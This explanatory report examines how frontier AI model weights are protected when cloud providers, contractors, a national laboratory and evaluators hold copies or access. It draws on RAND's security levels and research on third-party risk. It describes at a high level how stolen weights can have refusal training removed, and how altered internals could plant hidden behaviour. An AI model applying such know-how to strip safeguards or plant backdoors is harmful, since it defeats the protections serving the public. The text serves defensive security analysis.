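# Securing frontier model weights across cloud providers, contractors and partners: where an inter-organisational security strategy fits and where it fails

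## Who holds copies of a frontier model's weights, and what protecting them means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files, suitable chips and the code to run them can use the model. Some of the frontier companies, those building the most capable models of their time, keep the files secret and sell access to the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both do this with their leading models, but neither keeps its weights entirely to itself. Cloud companies run the models in their own data centres, one of those companies also holds a licence to OpenAI's models, and an American nuclear weapons laboratory has a copy on a classified machine. Protecting the weights therefore depends partly on the physical security, staff and logs of other organisations.

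*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve more attention than a developer's other assets. Reproducing a model takes data, chips and know-how, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan by which the numbers fit together, and the money to run the model, which RAND puts at under half a US cent for roughly 750 words. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many engineers need to know, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

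Stealing the weights also lets a thief get around the developer's safeguards. Some of these are outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, logs, and staff who close abusive accounts. They don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Others are in the weights themselves, chiefly the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which developers add through extra training before release. A thief can remove that too, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*.

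A developer cannot get back a copy of a model's weights that has leaked or been stolen. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the copy runs without any contact with the developer that would allow it to be shut down. Once a model is on the open internet, guarding the remaining copies has no point. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those were leaks, and nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

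The weight files run to terabytes, and RAND treated their size as an advantage for the defender because a large transfer is easier to spot or block. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. Both are right, depending on the speed of the connection. A terabyte takes about thirteen minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second, but more than eleven days if the link is limited to one megabyte a second. Whoever runs the network sets that limit, and in a rented data centre that may not be the developer.

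### Copies, compute and access

Developers share copies of the weights, the compute that runs them, and access to systems or to the model's outputs. These are easy to confuse, and a security measure for one may do nothing for another.

A copy is a full set of the weight files on equipment that another organisation can reach, and compute is the use of another organisation's chips. A developer that rents compute to run a model usually hands over a copy too, because the chips need the weights in memory. The host, the company that owns the data centre, may encrypt the stored files, but ordinary chips work on decrypted numbers, so the weights are readable inside the host's machine during use. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running software in hardware-protected memory that the host should be unable to read.

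Access ranges from a customer's chat window to a contractor's account on the developer's internal network. A chat customer has no direct access to the weights, but RAND's list of threats includes model extraction, which recovers a model from its answers, and distillation, which trains an imitation on them. An account on the internal network is more dangerous because an intruder can use it as a first step towards the machines that hold the weights.

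It also matters whether a person has physical access to a machine, logical access, or both. Physical access means being able to open the machine, attach a device to it or carry it off. Logical access means being able to read from it through software, with a password or a key.

### Who can reach the weights

Claude is the clearest case of copies spreading through cloud resale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer it to their cloud customers, Amazon and Google in a wide range of regions. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from this that the weights are stored in many ordinary data centres belonging to all three companies. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a cloud provider can offer a model in one region and answer the requests from another. Wherever a copy is stored, the cloud provider's staff can physically reach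 the machine. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic has cameras on site, or entry logs that the provider could not alter. He argued that an executive at the provider who wanted the weights could have the logs changed or a new installation redirected to a different machine.

Logical access to the weights is, or at least should be, narrower than physical access to the machines that hold them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud environment, and declined to discuss particular partners. A colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies have authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation is not the issue when a host's executives can more or less walk up to the machines.

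Microsoft has a stronger position with OpenAI than a host would, because it has legal rights in the models as well as the buildings. Under terms that Microsoft announced in April 2026, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. That announcement does not itemise the property, but an earlier one (OpenAI, 2025) listed the weights, the architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning the models among the items to which Microsoft retained rights. Microsoft's engineers may therefore have a legitimate reason to open files that an ordinary data centre technician should never see. Neither announcement gives the number of engineers who can do so. Microsoft is also a rival, and Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described the rewritten agreement as freeing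 it to compete directly with OpenAI. The number of hosts may well grow, since the April terms let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security carried the weights of o3, a reasoning model, into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model was installed on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was running there on a classified network by late August. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* had presented the deployment as joint work with Microsoft, so even this closely guarded copy involved a third organisation.

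Los Alamos staff control the building, the machine and its accounts. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers and do not need access to the weight files. The laboratory's machines have no connection to the wider internet, which makes remote theft far harder but also prevents OpenAI from monitoring or deleting the copy remotely.

RAND calls this on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. A bank or ministry that took a model on the same terms would, like the laboratory, have its own administrators controlling both the machine and the passwords, but it probably wouldn't have armed guards. The developer would have only the oversight that the contract allowed.

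Outside testers and data contractors usually have less direct access to the weights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because of OpenAI's varied work with external testers. Much testing consists of sending prompts and reading replies, sometimes from a version of the model with its safeguards off, and gives the tester no access to the weights or the machine running them. Tests that retrain the model or examine its inner workings require either a copy of the weights or an interface through which the developer runs the work on the tester's behalf.

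Data contractors, who write and grade training examples, can likewise do most of their work from the model's answers. Their accounts and those of other contractors still need protecting. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then on limited release, through access the company had given a third-party contractor. The group gained use of the model. This was a serious lapse, but a different one from losing the weights.

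### RAND's scale of protection

People in the field mostly use RAND's vocabulary to compare defences across these settings. RAND first listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. They range from guessed passwords and out-of-date software to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

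RAND then sorted attackers by resources and skills into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, it scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It used the scores to help define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it guards against. Each level also includes all measures from the levels below.

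| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts | Access controls and logs; encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Central, restricted storage; software interfaces that make copying harder; two independent layers of security |
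| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

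Several of the attack vectors on RAND's list involve partners, including vendors with access to information, the services and equipment that an organisation uses, and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. A single neglected copy can expose the weights even if every other copy is well protected, which is one reason RAND recommends keeping copies few and centralised. However, RAND's measures are meant for developers to improve their own security. Its scale describes how well a system resists attack, but not how a developer could bring a system it does not run up to the same level.

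### Where developers are said to stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies promises to protect weights as a common element of policies from twelve companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, which host models as well as develop them. Google DeepMind bases its targets on RAND's security levels, recommending about SL2 to about SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, however, finds that these plans are not detailed enough to be credible.

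Most estimates of the security levels companies have reached come from people outside them. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well behind. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at broadly SL3, with scattered SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, had described an SL4 control that lets only approved programs run. It had also limited outgoing data, but through the network, whereas SL4 requires limiting it through hardware.

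Anthropic itself claims a similar level of security. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, as Habryka quotes it, the company promises strong protection against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams, but not against state programmes that target it specifically. Whether that is enough depends on what the models can do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models it discusses because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown rapid gains in hacking ability, says developers should protect their riskiest internal models against at least OC4 attackers.

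These outside estimates assign a single security level to the company, as if one security team protected all its weights in one place. Habryka instead starts from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the compute providers that hold them. On that view, a developer could reach SL3 throughout its own network while its weights remained below SL3, because a provider held a less secure copy.

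The developer still owns the weights but no longer controls everything their secrecy depends on. Other industries have addressed versions of this problem with an inter-organisational security strategy, a plan for protecting information that covers the organisations sharing it as well as the one that owns it. People disagree about whether such a plan can protect frontier weights. Its supporters would hold every partner to the developer's own standard. Others put more trust in hardware that stops the host from reading what it runs, or would rather distribute fewer copies.

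## What research on security between organisations found and assumed

The idea of an inter-organisational security strategy comes from information systems research, a branch of business studies on how organisations use computers and data. Researchers in the field wrote about suppliers, outsourcing and shared databases well before frontier models existed. *Information Security Strategy in Organisations* (Horne, Ahmad and Maynard, 2015) reviewed what this literature meant by a security strategy and concluded that it needed to look beyond the single organisation. An extended version, *Organisational Information Security Strategy* (Horne, Maynard and Ahmad, 2017), reported the same counts but drew a narrower conclusion.

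### What the strategy literature covered

Horne and colleagues collected 45 papers, mostly by searching for the phrase "information security strategy" and then following citations backwards and forwards. They found little agreement on what such a strategy is. Three papers treated it as a document that managers write and share, seven treated it as a process that continues as threats change, and the other 35 did neither. Only nine papers had strategy as their main subject.

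They also sorted the papers by the level at which the strategy applied. Three papers placed it at the level of individuals, eight at groups within an organisation, 27 at the organisation as a whole and seven at relations between organisations. They recorded the higher level when a paper dealt with two, so seven may overstate how many papers were mainly about more than one organisation.

Horne and colleagues arranged the ideas in the papers they reviewed under three headings. Antecedents are the conditions that prompt an organisation to want a strategy, such as owning valuable information or facing regulation. Constituents are the parts of the strategy, such as risk management, technical controls and audits. Yields are the benefits, such as confidentiality and a protected competitive advantage. For an AI developer, an antecedent would be owning weights that foreign intelligence services want,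 a constituent would be a limit on who can copy them, and the yield would be keeping the weights secret. Horne and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that adopt more of the constituents get more of the yields.

The works discussed at the inter-organisational level cover the cost of external audits, information warfare between states, share prices after a breach, customers' trust in online transactions and the harmonising of national laws. All of these affect an organisation's security from outside, but none involves another company holding a copy of its secrets, so these works offer little advice about partners. The remark about outsourced security work appears under the organisational level instead.

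The definition of a security strategy narrowed between the two versions. The 2015 version defined it as an organisation-wide framework of elements "from individual up to inter-organisational level", informed by threats and meant to yield measurable benefits inside or outside the organisation. The 2017 version defined it as an "organisational-level model" that balances internal needs for information against external factors and yields benefits to the organisation. It dropped the word "measurable" and any benefit to outsiders. Horne and colleagues said they changed the level because the definitions they had found all placed strategy at the level of the organisation, in line with military and business usage.

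The "paradigm shift" asked of strategists also changed, from considering the inter-organisational level in the 2015 paper to considering the organisation's environment in the 2017 paper. A developer's environment includes regulators, competitors and, in a sense, hosts. But a host also has the weights on its machines, and the 2017 definition does not account for that difference.

### How much of the research rests on data

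Karlsson, Kolkowska and Prenkert (2016), in *Inter-organisational information security*, looked for studies of a situation closer to that of a developer and its partners, in which two or more organisations pursue a common business goal by sharing what each would otherwise treat as proprietary. Their searches of four databases for 1990 to 2014 produced 877 records, including duplicates. Removing the duplicates and the papers with a different focus left 66, of which they could analyse 64.

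They classified the papers by topic, using a model of a security system with four parts (organisation design and strategy, processes, technology, and people) and six links between them. A paper could count under more than one topic, so the 64 papers produced 66 classifications.

| Topic | What it covers | Classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation design and strategy | Whether and how to collaborate, and at what risk | 20 (30%) |
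| Governance | Managing and monitoring security processes | 19 (29%) |
| Technology | Technical means of preventing breaches | 13 (20%) |
| Enabling and support | The fit between technology and processes | 6 (9%) |
| Architecture | Frameworks for deploying processes and technology | 5 (8%) |
| Processes | Operational policies and procedures | 2 (3%) |
| Emergence | Whether people comply with the processes | 1 (1%) |
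| People, culture and human factors | Skills, values and shared habits, and whether people can use the technology | 0 |

The last row matters a lot for weights because a host's technicians and a contractor's staff have their own habits and skills. Karlsson and colleagues called the neglect of such topics an "unwarranted omission". The only study of compliance, by Johnson (2008), concerned employees whose use of file-sharing networks could accidentally leak financial information.

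Two of the technical papers anticipated current arguments about model weights. Hao and Cai (2011) proposed a cloud model that would give each sensitive application a confidential and verifiable environment, which is close to the aim of confidential computing. Xue and Li (2005) worked on 3D models that give an outside manufacturer the engineering detail it needs for assembly design but hide the sensitive parts, which leaves the partner with less to steal.

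Karlsson and colleagues then graded the papers by maturity, meaning how far each combined theory with evidence. The largest group, at 45%, used some theory to reflect on the subject but had no data beyond anecdotes. Another 11% had neither theory nor data, and 11% described a case without using theory. Only 14% used data to build a theory, and only 20% used data to test one. Even the 20% depends on a loose definition of theory, since they counted a design principle as one.

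Governance is the topic most relevant to managing partners, and there was even less evidence on it. Of the 19 governance papers, ten had theory without data, three had neither, two described practice, three built a theory from data, and one tested a theory. A developer that took a governance framework from this literature would therefore usually have only its inventors' reasoning to rely on. An untested framework can still work, but there was almost no evidence on whether partners follow such frameworks, or whether those that do lose fewer secrets. Karlsson and colleagues concluded that practitioners will find it difficult to adopt frameworks that nobody has validated.

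The field was improving. Six of 30 papers published up to 2008 used data to build or test a theory, compared with 16 of 34 published from 2009 to 2014.

### Whether later studies closed the gaps

Later researchers collected more data but did less to test the frameworks. They also changed the vocabulary, and much of the work on partners is now called third-party risk management or cyber supply chain risk management.

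Schinagl and Shahim (2020), in *What do we know about information security governance?*, applied the same maturity scale to 76 papers on security governance and found that 41% used data to build or test theory, compared with 34% for Karlsson and colleagues. The two samples are too different to show a trend, because the later one includes governance within a single organisation. Schinagl and Shahim concluded that most governance models still lacked validation. They also repeated an older criticism that the well-known security standards rest on an appeal to common practice. They called the literature on the governance of cloud services meagre.

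Data is scarcer on supply-chain cybersecurity than on cybersecurity in general. In *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches*, Liu and Babar reviewed 203 empirical studies of the causes and consequences of companies' cyber risk. Yet *Cyber risk management strategies and integration* (2024) still described knowledge of supply-chain cybersecurity as "scarce and predominantly conceptual or descriptive".

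The most recent large review, by Afifi, Hashem and Younis (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Concept*, covers 175 management articles published between 2014 and early 2025. Its largest cluster of terms includes governance, employee behaviour, awareness and organisational culture, so the research now covers people. However, the work in that cluster is largely about employee training, senior managers' commitment and chief information officers' experience, which mostly concern a company's own people. Karlsson and colleagues had asked for research on how employees and outsiders behave when organisations work together, and only the studies of trust between supply-chain partners come close to that.

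Afifi and colleagues also found that researchers use about a dozen overlapping names for the field and measure it in incompatible ways. Some base their questions on the functions in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework. Others use three dimensions of their own, or divide practices into internal and external ones. Two studies can therefore report that "supply chain risk management" improves resilience while measuring different things, which makes their results hard to combine.

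Meanwhile, researchers keep publishing new frameworks. *Towards a Holistic Conceptual Framework for Supply Chain and Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk* (Akçakaya, Mutlutürk and Metin, 2025) merges existing guidance into another framework. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) is a theoretical work on transitive trust, which is trust that passes along a chain of organisations.

Slapnicar, Vidmar and Tsen (2025) interviewed 33 specialists for *Process Theory of Supplier Cyber Risk Assessment*, 23 working in 18 organisations and ten consultants. They could find only six earlier qualitative studies of how organisations manage suppliers' cyber risk, each covering between two and eleven organisations. The usual procedure was to rate how critical a supplier was, check public information about it, send it a questionnaire of eight to 150 questions, and decide on a level of risk. Most organisations decided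 that level by subjective judgement. Some assessed a supplier carefully before signing a contract and never reassessed it. Only one interviewee had investigated a supplier's own suppliers, and had found 12 further companies managing the data.

Slapnicar and colleagues also surveyed 53 security experts to see whether such assessments identify risky suppliers. Each respondent rated one supplier's controls and reported whether it had notified them of an incident in the past year. Suppliers that had not reported an incident scored better on eight of 13 technical controls. The widest gap was for encryption, where these suppliers averaged 3.08 on a four-point scale and the others averaged 2.18. Slapnicar and colleagues suggest from this that assessment can be effective.

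The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three of the eight differences are significant at the usual 5% level and the other five meet a looser 10% standard. Respondents also rated suppliers after learning of any incident, which may have lowered their ratings. A more useful result for a developer may be that suppliers considered less critical reported incidents more often, since organisations tend to check those suppliers least. Slapnicar and colleagues warn that their volunteers probably came from the better-run organisations, so ordinary practice may be worse.

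The survey improves on argument without data, but it did not test whether any framework stops a capable attacker from stealing a secret through a partner, which a developer would need to know.

### Five assumptions about ownership and control

Much of this literature rests on what one might call the single-owner assumption: one organisation owns an asset, controls access to it, pays for its protection and bears the loss if somebody steals it. Horne and colleagues devote part of their 2017 paper to why strategists should make their assumptions explicit, but they do not list the ones behind the papers they reviewed. The passages they summarise contain at least five:

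1. One owner sets the security policy, and outside labour adheres to it.
2. The organisation's boundary separates insiders from outsiders.
3. The owner's expected loss sets the limit on security spending.
4. The loss falls mainly on the owner, who can measure it.
5. The owner can audit whether others comply.

Karlsson and colleagues openly question assumption 2, and Horne and colleagues have doubts about the measurement in assumption 4. Neither team disputes assumptions 1, 3 or 5 in its review.

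Assumption 1 is clearest in what Horne and colleagues wrote about outsourcing. They said that people who do outsourced security work need to "equally adhere to the security policies and strategy adopted by the parent organisation", a point they took from Baskerville, Spagnoletti and Kim (2014). In 2017 Horne and colleagues went further and described every activity in a security strategy, including those at the inter-organisational level, as "internally controlled".

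This suits a contractor who works on the client's systems under the client's rules, but it suits a cloud company much less well, because the cloud company has its own security policy and many other customers. Some specialists told Slapnicar and colleagues that they could not set their technical requirements too high, because no supplier in the country would then qualify. Karlsson and colleagues mention an older alternative, a framework by Kokolakis and Kiountouzis (2000) for organisations that keep different security policies and have to make them work together.

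Horne and colleagues use the boundary in assumption 2 to organise their material. They divide antecedents into those internal and external to the organisation, and summarise one view of strategy as chiefly technical controls against external threats. Karlsson and colleagues reject such a neat division. They write that the traditional perimeter "is dissolved" when organisations collaborate, because each has to let in "non-staff", a term that covers service providers, collaborators, authorities and customers.

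That describes a developer's position better, but only coarsely, since a host's engineer who can open the server and a customer typing into a chat window are both non-staff. Karlsson and colleagues found no papers about people, so they had no data on which of these outsiders a developer should treat as insiders.

Assumption 3 comes from Anderson and Choobineh (2008), whom Horne and colleagues cite for the rule that security budgets should be "bounded by expected probable losses". If a company estimates a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million, its expected loss is $1 million a year, and under this rule it should spend no more than that each year on prevention. Horne and colleagues note elsewhere that estimating the risk requires a record of past losses. No such public record exists for the weights of leading closed models.

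The rule also depends on the assumption that whoever bears the loss controls the budget, but a host pays for its own guards and locks. Economists have modelled how linked companies decide what to spend on security, and Karlsson and colleagues cite some of that work without discussing what it means for the rule. In practice, budgets are small. Slapnicar and colleagues report that even organisations worth billions of dollars usually have no more than three people assessing suppliers. An organisation that has never had an incident through a supplier may be unsure whether spending more would help.

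The list of yields reflects Assumption 4, because nearly all the inter-organisational benefits that Horne and colleagues name belong to the owner, including a protected share price, a lower risk of litigation and a good reputation. Researchers can measure some of these. Schinagl and Shahim cite studies in which the announcement of a breach cut a company's market value by between 1% and 2.1%. But this measures shareholders' losses. If criminals stole a model, removed its safeguards and used it against a hospital, the hospital's losses would affect the figure only to the extent that investors expected the developer to pay for them.

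Horne and colleagues question how security strategy has been measured. Of the eight papers that developed the concept, only three dealt with how to measure any part of it. They also complain that researchers defined measures for one level and applied them at another, and that intangibles such as employees' attitudes are harder to measure than technical controls. They do not ask who else might bear the loss. Schinagl and Shahim come closer to that question by reporting Matwyshyn's (2009) argument that companies have an ethical duty to improve security because they should not knowingly harm others.

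The passage on assumption 5 is brief. Horne and colleagues write that at the inter-organisational level "compliance must be audited", and explain how good documentation makes the auditor's work quicker and cheaper. They caution that compliance is only one part of security, but do not consider that the other organisation might refuse to let the auditor in.

Slapnicar and colleagues found that even the largest organisations were only starting to use their contractual rights to audit suppliers. Much of what suppliers provide instead contains little detail. A certificate under ISO 27001, the main international security standard, is a single page with no details of the controls. One interviewee said that suppliers share only the cover page of the report from a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

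Only the German bank in the sample monitored the leading cloud providers, and Slapnicar and colleagues attribute the lack of monitoring by the others to the providers' greater power. German banking rules require the bank to audit the providers, so every year it joins other European banks and insurers in sending a team of about 20 auditors to Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. All three companies offer Claude to their cloud customers, so a determined group of customers with a regulator's backing can gain access to audit them. The bank's chief IT auditor described reading a partner's full documentation on site and testing samples in person. That is far more than most customers manage, though a sample could easily miss one altered entry log.

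## The case for holding every partner to the developer's security standard

The German bank's yearly audits are evidence that a customer can inspect a cloud provider's operations, at least with a regulator's backing. One approach to shared weights builds on this by having the developer decide how well its weights need protecting, then require every organisation that holds or could reach a copy to protect them equally well, because a thief can choose which copy to target. A partner can use different measures from the developer's as long as they would stop the same attackers.

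Companies and governments already trust suppliers with valuable secrets. Apple and Nvidia send the designs of unreleased chips to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which also works for their competitors. The US government lets private contractors hold classified information, and Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret government work in 2014. These precedents support the argument but don't settle it. Stolen weights are easier to exploit than a stolen chip design, which is worth little without a factory that can make the chip, because a thief can rent the chips needed to run them. TSMC also sells no chips of its own design, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with those they host.

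A cloud provider may well guard a machine better than a young AI company would. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or closely related jobs. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Many of them were presumably working on Microsoft's own products, but no AI start-up could assemble a team of that size. A developer that moved its weights into its own data centres would have to recruit guards, technicians and repair crews, who could also open the machines.

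Developers also have more bargaining power than most cloud customers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so a theft of its weights would hurt them as investors. A developer spending on this scale has a better chance of getting a provider to meet its security standard than the organisations that Slapnicar and colleagues studied.

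### Third-party risk management, step by step

In third-party risk management, organisations classify their suppliers by risk, set security terms, check compliance and respond to suppliers' incidents. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the main American guidance. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it in response to a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 27036, a four-part international standard, covers both buyers and suppliers, from planning their relationship to ending it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, released in 2024, is much shorter and lists ten supply-chain outcomes for organisations to achieve. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow any of these documents.

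The work starts with an inventory of suppliers, what each provides and which systems depend on it. A list of suppliers is too coarse for weights, because one host may hold copies in several regions, as well as backups and temporary copies on the machines that serve the model. A developer would need to list each copy, its location, the key that decrypts it and the person responsible for it.

The next step is tiering, or sorting suppliers so that the riskiest get the most attention. The Cybersecurity Framework tells organisations to rank suppliers by criticality, which many companies take to mean how badly they would suffer if the supplier stopped work. That is a poor guide to the risk of a leak, because a small evaluation firm could close without customers noticing, yet its staff might be able to read the weights. A developer should therefore tier partners by access: those with a copy of the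 weights, those with an account on internal systems, and those who see only the model's answers.

Before signing, the buyer investigates the supplier, often by questionnaire. NIST released a fillable version of its own questionnaire in December 2025. The buyer then uses the contract to turn its requirements into duties that somebody can check. A clause requiring "industry-standard security" is nearly useless for this purpose, but an inspector can test one that bars any employee from opening the weights without a second person's approval.

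Suppliers have their own suppliers, so the contract needs a flow-down clause, which obliges the supplier to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. A host's subcontractors might include the data centre's landlord, a guard agency and a firm that repairs servers. The developer has no contract with any of them, so it relies on the host to enforce the terms. US defence contracts offer a working model. A contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet NIST's security requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and put the same clause in the relevant subcontracts.

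Audit rights let the developer check all this, and the contract should specify what the auditor may see, how much notice is required and who pays. The developer also needs evidence more specific than the usual certificates. Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold both for their clouds. A developer cannot tell from certificates that all four companies have whether a host meets the extra requirements it has set for its weights.

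Incident notice is the supplier's duty to tell the buyer about a security incident. A 72-hour deadline makes sense for stolen customer records, because the buyer can still warn people and change passwords. Model weights can be stolen within minutes, so a host would have to alert the developer on suspicion alone, and somebody on duty would need authority to cut the connection immediately. The Cybersecurity Framework calls for including suppliers in incident planning, which here would mean rehearsing that alert.

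The last step is deletion when the contract ends. If the host stores only encrypted weights and the developer controls the key, the developer can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This does not affect copies saved while the weights were decrypted for use, so the developer can only rely on the host's assurance that none remain.

Much of this guidance deals with harm from a supplier, such as malicious code hidden in a program. NIST presented the 2022 revision as help for organisations that "acquire and use technology products and services". But a host could deliver a flawless service and still lose the weights. The steps remain useful, but a developer has to use them to protect what it hands over rather than to check the quality of what it buys.

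### How cloud providers divide the work

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a standard arrangement called shared responsibility. In the simplest case, where the customer rents computing power, the provider protects the buildings, hardware, network and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers). The customer protects what it puts on top, including its operating systems, staff accounts, encryption keys and data. The provider is therefore at fault if a technician steals a disk, while the customer is at fault if it leaves a storage folder open to the internet.

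For weights, this division means the developer controls passwords and permissions, while the host controls physical access and the hypervisor. On ordinary machines, the hypervisor can read the memory of anything running on it. Even a developer that does its own share perfectly therefore depends on the host to keep the weights secure.

The provider's share grows when it sells the model as its own service. Amazon resells Claude and other companies' models through Bedrock. It has said that its own team owns and operates the accounts where the models run, and that the models' developers cannot access them. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers, because it hides their prompts from the developers, but it also stops a developer from directly checking how Amazon has secured its copy of the model.

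Some protections require work from both the developer and the host. A developer can restrict which of its own programs send data out, but only the host can limit what leaves the building over its cables. The host has little reason to do that for one customer unless the contract requires it. Holding a host to the developer's standard therefore means negotiating over the host's share of the work, which most customers accept as is.

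### What developers' policies ask of partners

Anthropic's policy used to state this idea explicitly. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required models with certain dangerous capabilities to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. Three of its four criteria covered threat modelling, security measures and audits. The fourth, headed "third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other three even when they ran on a partner's systems with different safeguards. Running a model elsewhere did not justify weaker protection, though the criterion strictly required only documentation.

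Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said then that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and named nine:

- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access according to role
- checks on the integrity of software
- logical separation from other systems
- protection against insiders
- audit logs
- penetration testing
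- approval controls on access to model deployments

These controls are sensible, and a large cloud provider probably had most of them already. They are less demanding than those Anthropic described for itself. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The nine controls include neither that limit nor physical security. They were only examples, so the contracts may cover both, but a host matters most in these two areas because it owns the network and the building. Anthropic also did not explain how it decides that a partner's control is equivalent to its own.

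Anthropic dropped the separate criterion when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, having found lists of required controls too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates in its regular risk reports. Those protections included the demand on partners, so the demand presumably still applies, but only by reference to the 2025 document. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust. A designated officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The looser wording is a problem for anyone who favours a common standard, because a host's contract needs a list of controls and cannot simply require measures that are "equally or more robust".

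OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less explicit about partners. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes supply-chain security and independent audits among the controls for highly capable models, but has no separate test for copies on other companies' machines. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, but has no separate provision for hosts. Google DeepMind has less need for one because its parent company owns data centres. A RAND level would be easier to write into a contract than "equivalent" because RAND specifies the attackers and the security measures.

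### Terms for outside evaluators

Evaluators are an awkward case because some of their tests need deep access a security team would rather refuse. Demand for that access is likely to last, because developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internal components where appropriate.

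Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, proposed terms for granting it. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and further consultations that together involved 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. They adopted three levels of access from earlier research:

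- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, and may be able to retrain the model on new data.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can reach everything, including the weights and the training data.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm, where "high" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. For theft of the model, they rated the ability to read its internals high. They rated the ability to send prompts medium, since a patient attacker could train an imitation on the answers. They judged the ability to change the internals the riskiest, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour.

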